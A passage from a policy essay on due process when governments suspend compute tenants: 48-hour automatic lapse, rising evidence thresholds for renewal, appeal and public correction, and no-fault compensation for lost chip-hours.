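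A suspension should end automatically after 48 hours unless an authority renews it on the basis of new evidence. Otherwise officials can leave a mistaken suspension in place to avoid admitting the error. The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly makes emergency changes to its compute thresholds lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. Renewals should also become harder to obtain, because customers who tolerate two lost days may leave after two weeks. If a later 48-hour period would cost an innocent tenant $20 million and still prevent an expected loss of $25 million, the probability needed to justify suspension rises from 17% to 44%.

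**Review and correction.** The tenant needs a quick way to appeal the suspension to someone who did not order it. A judge or technical panel could examine secret evidence in private and tell the tenant which facts it must explain, such as an unexplained job on a given date. If the government has publicly named the wrong company, it should withdraw the name just as publicly. It should also tell any governments that acted on the name, which may have frozen assets or cancelled contracts.

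**Compensation.** A government could pay an innocent tenant a fixed rate for each chip-hour lost, without requiring proof that officials were careless. In the example, this would cover the $1.44 million of idle time, and the tenant could claim separately for lost customers. Payment mostly moves the loss from the tenant to the taxpayer, so it doesn't lower W much unless it saves the tenant from bankruptcy. But it gives officials a reason to consider what their mistakes cost, and it makes honest companies more willing to cooperate. A tenant that falsified its records or ignored the first query could lose part of the payment.
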